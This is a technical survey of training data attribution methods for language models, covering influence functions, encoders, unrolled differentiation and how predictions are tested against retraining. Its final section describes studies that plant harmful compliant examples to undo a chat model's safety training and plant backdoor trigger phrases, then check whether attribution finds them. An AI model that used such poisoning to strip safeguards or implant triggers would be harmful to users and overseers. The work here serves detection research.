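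LoRIF adds two kinds of compression to LoGra's projected gradients:

1. It approximates each projected gradient matrix as a product $uv^\top$ of rank $c$, often 1, and stores only $u$ and $v$. At rank 1, a 64 by 64 matrix takes 128 numbers instead of 4,096.
2. It finds the $r$ strongest directions across all the training gradients and uses only these to describe the curvature.
3. For each query, it reads the stored factors and combines a plain inner product with a correction along the $r$ directions.

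Let $q_j$ and $t_j$ be the components of the projected query and training gradients along direction $j$, and $\sigma_j$ the curvature there. The score is

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(g_q^\top g_i - \sum_{j=1}^{r}\frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_j+\lambda}\,q_j t_j\Big).$$

Along each of the $r$ directions, the two terms add up to $q_j t_j/(\sigma_j+\lambda)$, the usual damped influence. LoRIF treats all other directions as having no curvature and divides by $\lambda$ alone, while Arnoldi's method discards them.

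The GPT-2 tests compared the methods at several index sizes.

| Method | Storage | LDS | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 2.1 GiB | 0.39 | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, rank 32 | 511 GiB | 0.34 | 287 s |
| LoGra | 575 GiB | 0.31 | 211 s |
| TrackStar | 575 GiB | 0.26 | 241 s |
| Gradient dot product | 575 GiB | 0.06 | 210 s |
| LoGra, smaller projection | 144 GiB | 0.21 | 56 s |
| LoRIF, rank 1 | 17 GiB | 0.21 | 26 s |
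| LoGra, smallest projection | 36 GiB | 0.14 | 16 s |

EK-FAC stores no training gradients and has the highest LDS, so compression loses some accuracy. Comparing the gradient dot product with LoGra shows how much the curvature correction matters, since both used projections of the same size. TrackStar's lower score may be partly due to its normalisation, because the LDS tests sums of scores.

Good predictions also took far more than 4,096 numbers per example. LoGra's 575 GiB index holds about 1.3 million numbers for each sequence, or one for every 64 weights in the layers it covers. Storing the same fraction of a 7-billion-entry gradient for each of a million examples would take about 220 TB. With about 83,000 numbers per sequence, LoGra's LDS was only 0.14. Larger models may need a smaller fraction, but the 8 GB figure is probably too low for an accurate index.

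LoRIF's main advantage is at small index sizes, where it nearly matched LoGra's LDS with about a ninth of the storage. For the same storage, a larger projection at rank 1 worked better than a smaller one at higher rank. Li and colleagues also removed 50 examples one at a time from a training set of 1,024 and retrained with 50 pairs of seeds to reduce noise. The average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGra.

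The tests on larger models used the tail-patch score introduced by Chang and colleagues, because retraining would have taken too much compute. This score measures how much one more training step on a query's top-ranked examples raises the query's probability. The tests used fine-tuning data for OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-70B, with 3.8 million examples in the largest set and 1,000 queries per model.

| Model and method | Tail-patch score | Storage | Query time |
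|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, LoGra | 0.55% | 1,639 GiB | 782 s |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF, small index | 0.50% | 81 GiB | 36 s |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF, large index | 0.99% | 647 GiB | 470 s |
| Apertus-70B, LoGra | 0.18% | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 s |
| Apertus-70B, LoRIF | 0.39% | 1,335 GiB | 844 s |

A tail-patch test measures how one extra training step on a set of examples changes the finished model, which may differ from the effect of leaving those examples out of training. The query times also exclude building the index, which still requires a gradient for every training example. Li and colleagues shortened long sequences to reduce this computation, and did not test LoRIF on a pretraining corpus.

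### Encoders trained to predict influence

An encoder is a small model that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Comparing embeddings is much faster than comparing gradients, but ordinary encoders measure similarity of meaning, which can be a poor guide to influence. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, therefore trained an encoder on the results of actual training runs. They call the method AirRep:

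1. Fine-tune a language model with 500 million parameters on each of 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples.
2. Record each fine-tuned model's loss on held-out examples.
3. Train an encoder with 30 million parameters so that, for each held-out example, its scores rank the subsets in the order of those losses.

Datamodels also learn from many training runs, but they fit a separate weight for each training example. AirRep's encoder computes embeddings from text, so AirRep can score examples that were in none of the runs it learned from. To score a group, it gives more weight to the members whose embeddings have the largest inner products, in absolute value, with the query's embedding.

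AirRep's average LDS on four fine-tuning datasets was 0.26, with 384 numbers per example. LoGra scored 0.18 with 18,432 numbers per example, and AirRep's encoder scored 0.08 before AirRep's training. Much of the lead over LoGra came from how AirRep combines the examples in a group, since a version that averaged their embeddings scored 0.20. The test also suits AirRep, because AirRep is trained to rank random subsets by their effect on the loss, which is almost exactly what the LDS measures.

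The training runs take the same amount of computation however many examples are scored. Sun and colleagues estimated that beyond about 475,000 examples, a version of AirRep would take less total computation than a small LoGra index with similar accuracy. With 24 GPU-hours, AirRep could process over 100 million examples and LoGra about 2 million. The encoder also worked for models with up to 7 billion parameters without retraining. All these tests concerned fine-tuning, where thousands of short runs are practical.

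Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), in *Influcoder*, avoid those runs by training an encoder to imitate gradient scores. They use LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model while keeping its original weights fixed, and compute gradients only for the added matrices. The method has three steps:

1. Compute and project these gradients for a sample of training examples and queries.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between each pair, which is the inner product after dividing both gradients by their lengths.
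3. Train the encoder so that the cosine similarities of its embeddings reproduce this ranking.

Influcoder processed examples 35 times as fast as LoGra for the 4-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-4B. In a test with Pythia-1B, Kachler and colleagues hid 66 toxic examples in each of two sets of 10,000 conversations. On one set, Influcoder had an average precision of 0.65. The gradient method LESS scored 0.66, and the encoder scored 0.54 before Influcoder's training. Influcoder took about six minutes, including training, and LESS took 80.

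Kachler and colleagues measured how well the encoder reproduced gradient similarities, but did not report an LDS. The similarities include no curvature correction, and even an encoder that matched them perfectly would repeat any errors in them. Accuracy also fell sharply on kinds of text absent from the encoder's training data. This is a particular problem in searches for an unexpected source of some behaviour, because nobody knows in advance which kinds of text to train the encoder on.

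### Adjusting the model on the query

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverse the calculation. Instead of asking how training on an example would affect the query, they train on the query and measure the effect on each example. Their method, DABGO, has three steps:

1. Starting from the trained model, take ten steps that lower the loss on the query. Separately, take ten steps that raise it.
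2. Compute the loss of every training example under both adjusted models.
3. Rank the examples by the absolute difference between the two losses.

Each step multiplies the query's gradient by the inverse of $F$, a rough curvature matrix that treats every parameter separately. If the total movement is small, the two models have parameters $\theta^* \pm \eta F^{-1}\nabla f$, where $f$ is the loss on the query and $\eta$ combines the step size and the number of steps. The difference between their losses on example $i$ is then approximately

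$$2\eta\,\nabla\ell_i^\top F^{-1}\nabla f.$$

This is proportional to the usual influence score because the formula is symmetric in the two gradients. Computing losses takes only forward passes, so DABGO needs no gradients for individual examples at query time. Moving in both directions also cancels the second-order error that moving in only one direction would leave. However, because DABGO takes the absolute value, its scores don't distinguish examples that help with the query from those that hurt.

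Berdoz and colleagues tested DABGO on two small GPT-2-style models, one trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and the other on 2 million tokens of books. They used an absolute version of the tail-patch score, which counts both increases and decreases in the query's probability. For the top three Wikipedia passages, the average change was 101% for DABGO, 91% for a word-overlap search, 6% for TrackStar and 4% for random passages. DABGO's average was 83% when it used only the steps that raise the query's loss. For the top passage alone, the word-overlap search did better than DABGO.

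This measure favours DABGO, which also ranks examples by absolute changes after a few training steps. The comparison left out the part of TrackStar's curvature matrix that depends on the type of query. Berdoz and colleagues also retrained the book model without each method's top 20, 50 or 100 passages, though for only four queries. Removing the passages DABGO ranked highest raised the loss most.

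DABGO has no index to reuse, so every query requires two forward passes over the whole corpus. If a forward pass takes a third as much computation as a training pass, 100 queries would take about as much computation as 67 training passes. An index of projected gradients takes about one training pass to build, regardless of the number of queries.

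## Differentiating through the training run

The influence formula describes how an optimum moves, so it is poorly suited to a network that never reached one. The alternative is to differentiate through the training run, which researchers call unrolling. Training is a sequence of differentiable updates, so the chain rule gives the derivative of the final parameters with respect to any data weight. Unrolling doesn't require an optimum or an inverse Hessian, and it accounts for the optimiser, the learning rate and when the model saw each example.

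### Following a weight change through the updates

Suppose training uses mini-batch gradient descent with learning rate $\eta_t$ and $B$ examples per batch:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta_t}{B}\sum_{i\in\text{batch } t} w_i\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t).$$

Let $u_t$ be the derivative of the parameters after $t$ updates with respect to the data weight $w_m$ of example $m$. (The derivative with respect to $\epsilon$ is $N$ times as large.) Differentiating the update gives

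$$u_{t+1} = (I-\eta_t H_t)\,u_t - \frac{\eta_t}{B}\nabla\ell_m(\theta_t),$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch's average loss, and the last term is present only if the batch contains example $m$. The derivative starts at zero, because the initial parameters don't depend on the data. The last term is the push that each use of the example gives the parameters. The factor $I-\eta_t H_t$ shrinks the accumulated effect in directions of positive curvature, as long as the learning rate is not too large.

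For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, suppose training starts at the optimum of 4, uses all four numbers in every batch and has a step size of 0.1. The gradient of the 10's loss is −6, so each update shrinks the derivative by a tenth and then adds $0.1 \times 6/4 = 0.15$. The derivative is 0.15 after one update, 0.285 after two and 0.98 after ten. It approaches 1.5, where the shrinkage equals the 0.15 added. This limit is the influence formula's result, 6 per unit of $\epsilon$, divided by the number of examples, four.

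After ten updates, the derivative predicts that removing the 10 would lower the estimate by 0.98, and the actual fall is 1.08. In the limit, the prediction is 1.5 and the actual fall is 2, so the linear prediction is more accurate over the short run.

How quickly the effect settles depends on the curvature. With the same step size and a push of 0.1 per update, the effect grows as follows.

| Updates | Curvature 1 | Curvature 0.01 | Curvature 0 |
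|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 63 | 100 |
| Limit | 1 | 100 | none |

The effect of reweighting settles within 100 updates in the steep direction but keeps growing in the flat ones. The undamped influence formula gives the limit of this effect, which a real run may never approach in its flatter directions. Unrolling gives the effect at the update where training stopped. If the curvature is negative, the accumulated effect grows by a constant factor at every update, which can cause serious problems in a long run.

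### TracIn and SOURCE

Satoshi Hara and colleagues used unrolling for data attribution in 2019 with a method called SGD-influence. It requires storing the parameters from every update, which takes too much memory for a large model, so some researchers unrolled only the last epoch. Two later methods used fewer computing resources by approximating the recursion.

TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020, adds up gradient dot products at several saved checkpoints, each weighted by the learning rate. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) classes both TracIn and SGD-influence as trajectory-based methods. TracIn keeps the pushes from the recursion but leaves out the factors $I-\eta_t H_t$, which account for how later training changes an earlier effect, so it can't distinguish lasting effects from temporary ones. In the four-number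 example, it would give a derivative of 15 after 100 updates, ten times the limit.

SOURCE keeps the shrinkage but averages it. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, divide the run into a few segments. Within each segment, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* explains, SOURCE treats gradients and curvature as independent and as having the same distribution throughout. The product of many different factors then becomes a power of one average factor. In a direction with average curvature $\sigma$, a segment of $K$ updates at learning rate $\eta$ replaces the $1/\sigma$ of the influence formula with

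$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma},$$

and each later segment multiplies the result by its own $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$. For the ten updates above, this gives a derivative of 0.95 instead of 0.98. The curvature comes from EK-FAC, whose fitted eigenvalues supply a value of $\sigma$ for each direction.

SOURCE needed only six checkpoints in the experiments. It predicted the effects of removing groups of examples better than earlier methods on regression, image, text classification and language modelling tasks. The advantage was clearest for networks that had not converged or had trained in several stages, such as first on one dataset and then on another. An ordinary influence function can't separate such stages, because it treats the final parameters as optimal for both datasets at once.

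### REPLAY

Following $u_t$ forward requires a separate vector, as long as the parameter list, for every training example. Going backward from the query is much cheaper when there are many examples. Let $\Delta_t$ be the derivative of the measured quantity with respect to the parameters after $t$ updates. For plain gradient descent, the calculation has four steps:

1. Train the model, keeping a way to recover the parameters and the batch at every update.
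2. Set $\Delta_T$ to the gradient of the measured quantity at the final parameters.
3. Go through the updates in reverse. For each example in batch $t$, record the contribution $-\frac{\eta_t}{B}\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t)^\top\Delta_{t+1}$, then set $\Delta_t = (I-\eta_t H_t)\,\Delta_{t+1}$.
4. Add up each example's contributions over the whole run.

In the four-number example, if the measured quantity is the mean, $\Delta_{10}$ is 1 and each step back multiplies it by 0.9. The 10 contributes 0.15 at the last update, 0.135 at the one before and 0.058 at the first, and its contributions over all ten updates add up to 0.98. The same pass gives totals of −0.49 for the 1, −0.33 for the 2 and −0.16 for the 3.

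With optimisers such as Adam, the state also includes running averages of past gradients and their squares, and the recursion differentiates through those too. The result is a metagradient, the derivative of a trained model's output with respect to a choice made before training. The same calculation works for other choices, such as the learning rate.

Step 1 is the difficult one because of the storage it needs. If standard software differentiated the entire run as one calculation, it would have to store terabytes of intermediate results, even for a small digit classifier. Saving only the state after each update takes less space, but a model with a billion parameters trained with Adam has about 12 GB of state, so 1,000 updates would still take about 12 TB. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) solves this with an algorithm called REPLAY,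 which saves a few states and recomputes the others as needed.

For a run of 1,000 updates, REPLAY could save every 100th state. To go backward, it restarts from state 900 and repeats the last 100 updates, saving every tenth state. It then restarts from state 990 and repeats the last ten updates, saving every state. After differentiating through those ten updates, it deletes their states and moves to the ten before them. With $k$ branches at each level and $T$ updates, this takes memory for about $k\log_k T$ states and enough computation to run training $1+\log_k T$ times. In this example $k$ is 10, so REPLAY needs memory for about 30 states, or 360 GB, and the computation of four runs. The replayed updates have to match the originals, so the data order and every other random choice must be fixed.

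### Why training has to be smooth

An exact derivative can still be useless for prediction. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training routines, the metagradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful for improving the training setup. If the measured quantity changes erratically as an example's weight changes, its slope at one point is a poor predictor of what happens when the example is removed.

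They check for this by training three times, moving the setup $w$ by the same small amount $h$ in a direction $v$ each time. The second difference

$$\frac{\big|f(w+2hv)-2f(w+hv)+f(w)\big|}{h^2}$$

is small if the two steps change the output by nearly equal amounts. They call this property metasmoothness. The check doesn't require a metagradient, so numerical errors in REPLAY can't affect it.

Differentiating through an ordinary training routine can fail. Adam, for example, divides by the square root of the running average $v_t$ of squared gradients. The derivative of $\sqrt{v_t}$ is $1/(2\sqrt{v_t})$, which is 500,000 when $v_t$ is $10^{-12}$. Adding a constant of $10^{-6}$ inside the root reduces it to about 500. Other changes may be necessary, and finding a smooth version of a given routine can take work.

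Ilyas and Engstrom offer a simpler workaround, which is to train normally for a few hundred updates and start differentiating from there. The method then can't attribute anything to the data seen in those first updates. The requirements are harder to meet for a model someone else has already trained, because its training routine may not be smooth, and repeating it exactly requires the original data order and settings.

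### MAGIC's predictions

MAGIC uses REPLAY to calculate the influence of every training example on one query. It predicts the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up their influences. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it against models retrained with the same initial parameters and data order, which is the single-run comparison they designed it for.

In one test, Ilyas and Engstrom trained a ResNet-9 image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 12 epochs. With random sets of 1% of the images removed, MAGIC had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.96, while existing methods scored about 0.25. In another, they used LoRA to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model from Google, on about 300,000 instruction examples. With 1% of the examples removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, and the existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions were also the right size, while TRAK and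 EK-FAC gave values of the wrong order of magnitude that had to be rescaled before plotting.

The comparison favours MAGIC somewhat, because a method designed to predict the average over seeds loses accuracy when tested on one particular run. The deletions were also random, which is the easiest case for adding up influences.

Predictions became less accurate as the share of training examples removed rose towards 20%. Ilyas and Engstrom attribute this to curvature, since even an exact slope is accurate only for small changes in the example weights. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports results for smaller removals. For their own ResNet-9 models, the exact influence had an LDS of 0.91 with 1% removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from simple stories, the LDS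 was above 0.99 in both cases.

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each query, which takes as much compute as three to five training runs. For one CIFAR-10 image, this took 15 minutes on one GPU. TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long, but most of that was preparation they can reuse for later queries, so their average time per query falls with more queries, while MAGIC's does not. At three to five training runs per query, one query about the first pretraining phase of the largest Olmo 3 model would cost about $6 million to $10 million.

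### A test during pretraining

The successful tests covered training an image classifier and fine-tuning language models, both of which involve much shorter runs than pretraining. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tried MAGIC on language models trained from scratch. Half the training data was web text and half was arithmetic, written as worked examples, isolated facts, verbal procedures or code traces. The training data included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. The researchers measured the loss on the second kind.

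For a model with 86 million parameters, the backward pass over the full run overflowed. The running derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per update, which multiplies it by more than $10^{50}$ over 30,518 updates. The usual 32-bit number format can only represent values up to about $3\times10^{38}$. As a result, 44.7% of the scores for individual blocks (passages of 512 tokens) were not finite numbers.

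Lee and colleagues then limited the size of the derivative during the backward pass, without altering the model's training. Every score became finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. With just 12 retrained models per test, neither score was statistically distinguishable from zero, though a modest correlation remains possible. Limiting the derivative also means the result is no longer the exact influence. A larger constant in Adam's square root did not help, because the model then failed to learn arithmetic at all.

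Attribution worked far better over shorter stretches of training. Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints of a model with 152 million parameters, continued training each for 100 updates, and attributed only those updates. For each checkpoint, they removed a random 1% of the blocks and retrained, 48 times in total, and computed the LDS for eight problems.

| Test problems solved at the start (of 200) | Median LDS | Range across queries |
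|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.98–1.00 |
| 17 | 0.86 | 0.78–0.96 |
| 89 | 0.99 | 0.98–1.00 |
| 174 | 0.99 | 0.99–0.99 |

The score was lowest where the model was just beginning to solve the problems. A gradient dot product at the starting checkpoint scored only 0.21 and 0.13 on the two 152-million-parameter windows where it was tested. It also did badly on the smaller model, even though it plausibly ranked arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful.

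On the smaller model, the LDS fell quickly as the stretch got longer. With 256 blocks per update, it was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 updates, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. With 64 blocks per update, it was only 0.08, but that run also had more updates, so the separate effects of batch size and length are unclear.

These windows were separate from the original run and used blocks the model had not yet seen, in batches of 512 instead of 64. Their high scores therefore show that MAGIC can explain a short continuation of training, but it has not yet been validated as an account of how the full run produced the finished model.

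The rankings of individual blocks also depended heavily on the run. When Lee and colleagues repeated a window on identical blocks with a different optimiser, batch size or smoothing constant, the rank correlations between the scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Across seeds, they ranged from 0.00 to 0.08. Averaging over seeds can in principle recover a block's typical effect, but it would take many runs. If the scores from any two runs correlate at 0.05, an average over 20 runs would correlate at only about 0.7 with the true average.

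Patterns across the four formats were more stable. When the skill was appearing, worked examples and isolated facts were more than twice as common among both the 5% most helpful and the 5% most harmful blocks as in the data as a whole. The model was therefore sensitive to these formats, but not every block in them was useful.

Lee and colleagues tested which formats the model needed by removing each one for eight epochs, starting from the checkpoint where the model solved 17 problems.

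| Blocks removed | Problems solved afterwards (of 200) |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Isolated facts | 126 |
| Code traces | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 144 |
| Random selection | 148 |

The order of these four formats matched their order among the most helpful blocks. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because two orderings of four items match by chance one time in 24. The worked examples also had the same layout as the test problems, so removing them took away practice in the answer format as well as in arithmetic.

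### Where the errors come from

Deng and colleagues studied why unrolled estimates go wrong. They measured the effect of leaving one example out of a single update and then continuing the run unchanged. They started from an efficient version of SGD-influence, which assumes plain gradient descent even if the model was trained with AdamW, the version of Adam used to train most modern models.

This mismatch matters because AdamW scales each parameter's step using its running averages. Leaving out an example changes those averages, which also affects later steps. Deng and colleagues therefore tracked the perturbation's effect on both the parameters and the averages. The rank correlation with retraining improved in every setting.

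| Model and data | Learning rate | Plain gradient descent assumed | AdamW followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10⁻⁵ | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

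Most of the remaining error came from treating each update as linear. The error at each update grows with the learning rate, and these errors build up over the rest of the run. The correlations within a batch were nearly perfect for updates close to the end of training, even at the highest learning rate. Lowering the learning rate reduces the error, but the model also learns less from the same number of updates.

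MAGIC, which Deng and colleagues did not analyse, already differentiates through the real optimiser and uses exact second derivatives. But it still extrapolates from a slope, so the effect of run length that Deng and colleagues found probably helps explain the failures in *MathaMAGICal*. Lee and colleagues also suggest this.

They also derived an estimate of each score's error that doesn't require retraining. It adds up one term per update, and each term grows with the learning rate and with the square of the predicted parameter shift. On two small MNIST networks, the estimate's rank correlation with the real error was between 0.83 and 0.89. A researcher could use it to set aside the least reliable scores. The same trade-off appeared when they chose examples during training by their predicted effect some number of updates later. Looking ahead 5 updates worked best at a learning rate of 0.01,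 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001.

### Many queries from fewer backward passes

MAGIC would need 500 backward passes for 500 queries. Chen and colleagues reduce this number. Because differentiation is linear, starting a backward pass from a weighted sum of query gradients gives the same weighted sum of the queries' influence scores. A few well-chosen sums might be enough to estimate the scores for every query.

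Suppose two training examples have influences of (2, 0) on one query and (0, 1) on another. A single pass for the sum of the queries returns (2, 1). The best estimate for each query is the multiple of (2, 1) closest to its true scores, which is (1.6, 0.8) for the first and (0.4, 0.2) for the second. The second estimate ranks the examples in the wrong order because the first query's larger scores dominate the sum. If the first query is given half the weight, the pass returns (1, 1), and neither query dominates.

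One forward pass through training supplies the inner products needed to find the closest multiple for every query, so the unknown scores aren't required. Chen and colleagues present two ways of choosing the sums. MAGE chooses them to minimize the total squared error, so queries with large influences matter most. SPELL gives the queries roughly equal importance and does better on the LDS. With 500 queries and 1% of the data removed, the scores were as follows.

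| Backward passes | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | Language model, stories |
|---|---|---|
| 50, each for one query | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 50, SPELL | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100, each for one query | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 100, SPELL | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500, exact influence | 0.91 | 0.995 |

SPELL makes better use of a small number of passes, but with a fifth of the passes it still reaches only about half of MAGIC's accuracy. Choosing better sums could improve this only slightly. When Chen and colleagues computed all 500 sets of scores and used them to choose 50 directions, the LDS was only 0.39 for the image classifier and 0.46 for the language model. The influences on different queries seem to vary in too many ways for a small number of passes to capture. The tests did not include EK-FAC or TRAK, so it is unclear which method would be best for the same amount of computation.

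### Going beyond the first derivative

All these methods use a slope to predict the effect of removing training examples. In *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, Gunn (2026) proposes a way to include higher derivatives, which describe curvature and interactions between examples. The method would also let someone choose the query after training. For example, an artist could ask whether a model would have produced a particular image if none of the artist's work had been in the training data.

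The idea is easiest to follow with first derivatives alone. It has three steps:

1. Assign every training example a random weight change, and follow the combined effect forward through training. Repeat this for many independent sets of random changes, storing the resulting derivative of the parameters each time.
2. For a new query, calculate how the measured quantity responds to each stored derivative.
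3. To predict the effect of one example, multiply each response by the random change assigned to that example, and average the products with suitable scaling.

The other examples' contributions cancel on average, because their random changes are unrelated to the chosen example's. Gunn's full scheme tracks several orders of derivative in each run, and uses random complex numbers so that the averages are also correct for the higher orders.

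To reach a prediction error of $\varepsilon$, the scheme multiplies the storage and the computation for training and prediction by about $1/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This factor is about 100 for an error of 0.1 and about 10,000 for an error of 0.01. With enough computation, the prediction can be as accurate as desired, which is not true of a method that uses only a slope.

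The guarantee depends on an assumption that Gunn calls stability. In its simplest form, the assumption is that the Taylor coefficients of the measured quantity, as a function of the data weights, shrink in overall size faster than exponentially as the order $r$ rises. These coefficients are the derivatives of order $r$ divided by $r!$. The assumption held in Gunn's small set of experiments with microgpt, a minimal language model, but long training runs may not satisfy it. In the full run that Lee and colleagues studied, the first derivatives alone reached about $10^{30}$ before they overflowed.

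## Testing the predictions by retraining language models

MAGIC predicted the results of retraining almost perfectly over short fine-tuning runs, but *MathaMAGICal* found little agreement between predictions and retraining over a full pretraining run. Retraining most language models to check predictions is too expensive, so researchers rely on weaker tests, whose results appear to conflict.

### Four kinds of test

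| Test | Procedure | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random-subset retraining | Train on many random subsets and compare the outcomes with the predictions | The scores put random changes to the data in the right order |
| Removal of top-ranked examples | Remove the highest-ranked examples, retrain, and compare with removing other examples | The top of the ranking matters more than the comparison group |
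| Recovery of known examples | Plant or label some examples and check how high they rank | The method finds examples of the expected kind |
| Agreement with the PBRF | Adjust a finished model for one example and compare the change with the prediction | The calculation is accurate for a small, local adjustment |

A removal test needs good comparison groups because removing any data changes a model somewhat. Researchers therefore also remove a random group of the same size. Another useful comparison is to remove texts that share many words with the query, usually chosen with a search formula called BM25. If this harms the model as much as removing the texts ranked highest by the influence function, a text search would have worked as well. Even a clear success gives little evidence about whether the middle of the ranking is correct or the scores are the right size.

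Recovery tests need only one trained model, but they rely on the assumption that the known examples caused the behaviour. That assumption is reasonable for a secret trigger phrase that appears nowhere else in the data, but less so for a common fact, which the model could have learned from many texts. Unexpected kinds of example can also influence the behaviour, and the test then counts a correct identification of one as an error.

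Agreement with the PBRF is the narrowest of the four, because it doesn't tell us what a new training run would produce.

### Limits of the linear datamodeling score

The LDS compares only rankings. A method that predicts changes a thousand times too large can still score 1. A developer therefore can't tell from a high LDS whether removing a source would reduce toxic output by 1% or by half.

Seed noise also puts a ceiling on the score. Let $S$ be the standard deviation of the average outcomes across subsets, let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation across seeds for one subset, and let $R$ be the number of models trained on each subset. Even perfect predictions of the averages would then have a correlation with the measured outcomes of only about

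$$\frac{S}{\sqrt{S^2+\sigma^2/R}}.$$

| Seed noise relative to subset effects, $\sigma/S$ | 1 model per subset | 10 models | 50 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.87 |

Rank correlations behave similarly. An LDS of 0.4 could be close to the best possible score in one experiment and poor in another, so scores from different papers are hard to compare. Researchers can estimate the highest score any method could reach by training a second set of models on the same subsets with new seeds. It is roughly the square root of the correlation between the two sets of outcomes. Fixing the seed, as in the tests of MAGIC, removes this limit.

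Random subsets also differ from the removals people usually care about. Suppose 10,000 documents in a corpus concern one topic. A random half of the corpus will almost always contain between 4,900 and 5,100 of them, so the LDS tests the effect of small changes in that number, but not the effect of removing the topic entirely. Even for a group of 20 documents, only about one random half in a million leaves out all of them.

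Finally, the LDS requires so much retraining that Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, consider it infeasible beyond fairly small language models.

### Datamodels

Datamodels use retrained models to make the predictions as well as to test them. If models trained on random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ give the measured quantities $y_1,\dots,y_m$ for a query, Ilyas and colleagues choose a weight $\beta_i$ for every training example $i$ so as to minimise

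$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m\Big(y_j-\beta_0-\sum_{i\in S_j}\beta_i\Big)^2+\kappa\sum_i|\beta_i|.$$

The last term is a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero. It helps because a dataset of 50,000 images has 50,000 weights to estimate, and only a few images matter much for any one prediction. The same trained models can be reused for every query, but each query needs its own regression.

The calculation uses no gradient or Hessian, so the weights describe average effects over large changes in the data. The two identical examples from the discussion of group removal illustrate this. Adding one copy raises the coefficient they determine by 0.043 when the other copy is present and by 0.909 when it is absent. Over random halves of the data, the fitted weight is about 0.476, the average of these two effects.

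| Change from the full data | Datamodel | Influence formula | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one copy | −0.476 | −0.023 | −0.043 |
| Remove both copies | −0.952 | −0.045 | −0.952 |

The datamodel accurately predicts the effect of removing the copies together but greatly overestimates the effect of removing only one. Which method is better therefore depends on which removal one wants to predict.

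The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. An eight-GPU machine could train 300,000 small image classifiers in about a week. The language models in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* have only 67 million parameters, but each took about 21 GPU-hours to train, so training 300,000 of them would take more than 6 million GPU-hours.

### Planted examples in fine-tuning data

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions perform poorly in most settings. They used LoRA to fine-tune two chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters, and ran recovery tests with three gradient methods: the gradient dot product, LiSSA and DataInf. DataInf saves computation by inverting the curvature of each example separately and averaging the results. For comparison, they also ranked training examples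 by how closely the model's internal activations on them matched its activations on the query.

In the first task, they mixed 20 harmful requests, each with a compliant answer, into different amounts of harmless data. Fine-tuning on this data undid the model's safety training. With 230 harmless examples in the mix, the share of harmful requests that Llama 2 answered rose from 0.2% to 90%. They then used the fine-tuned model's harmful answers as queries and checked how often the top-ranked training example was one of the 20 harmful ones.

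| Harmful share of the data | Gradient dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | Activation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| 25% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| 8% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |

In the last row, the gradient methods did worse than picking an example at random, which would succeed 8% of the time. Estimation noise alone would give results close to 8%, so something pushed harmless examples to the top of the ranking. A likely cause is that a few of them had very large gradients, which raised their scores because the scores aren't normalised.

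Results were similar on the other two tasks. In one, the methods had to find training examples of the same category as the query. The gradient methods did this correctly 94% to 99% of the time for arithmetic problems, but only 14% to 54% for ten kinds of grammatical transformation. In the other, Li and colleagues planted backdoors, which are trigger phrases that make a model misbehave. The gradient methods found a matching example 72% to 82% of the time with one trigger and 16% to 43% with five. Activation similarity scored at least 88% throughout.

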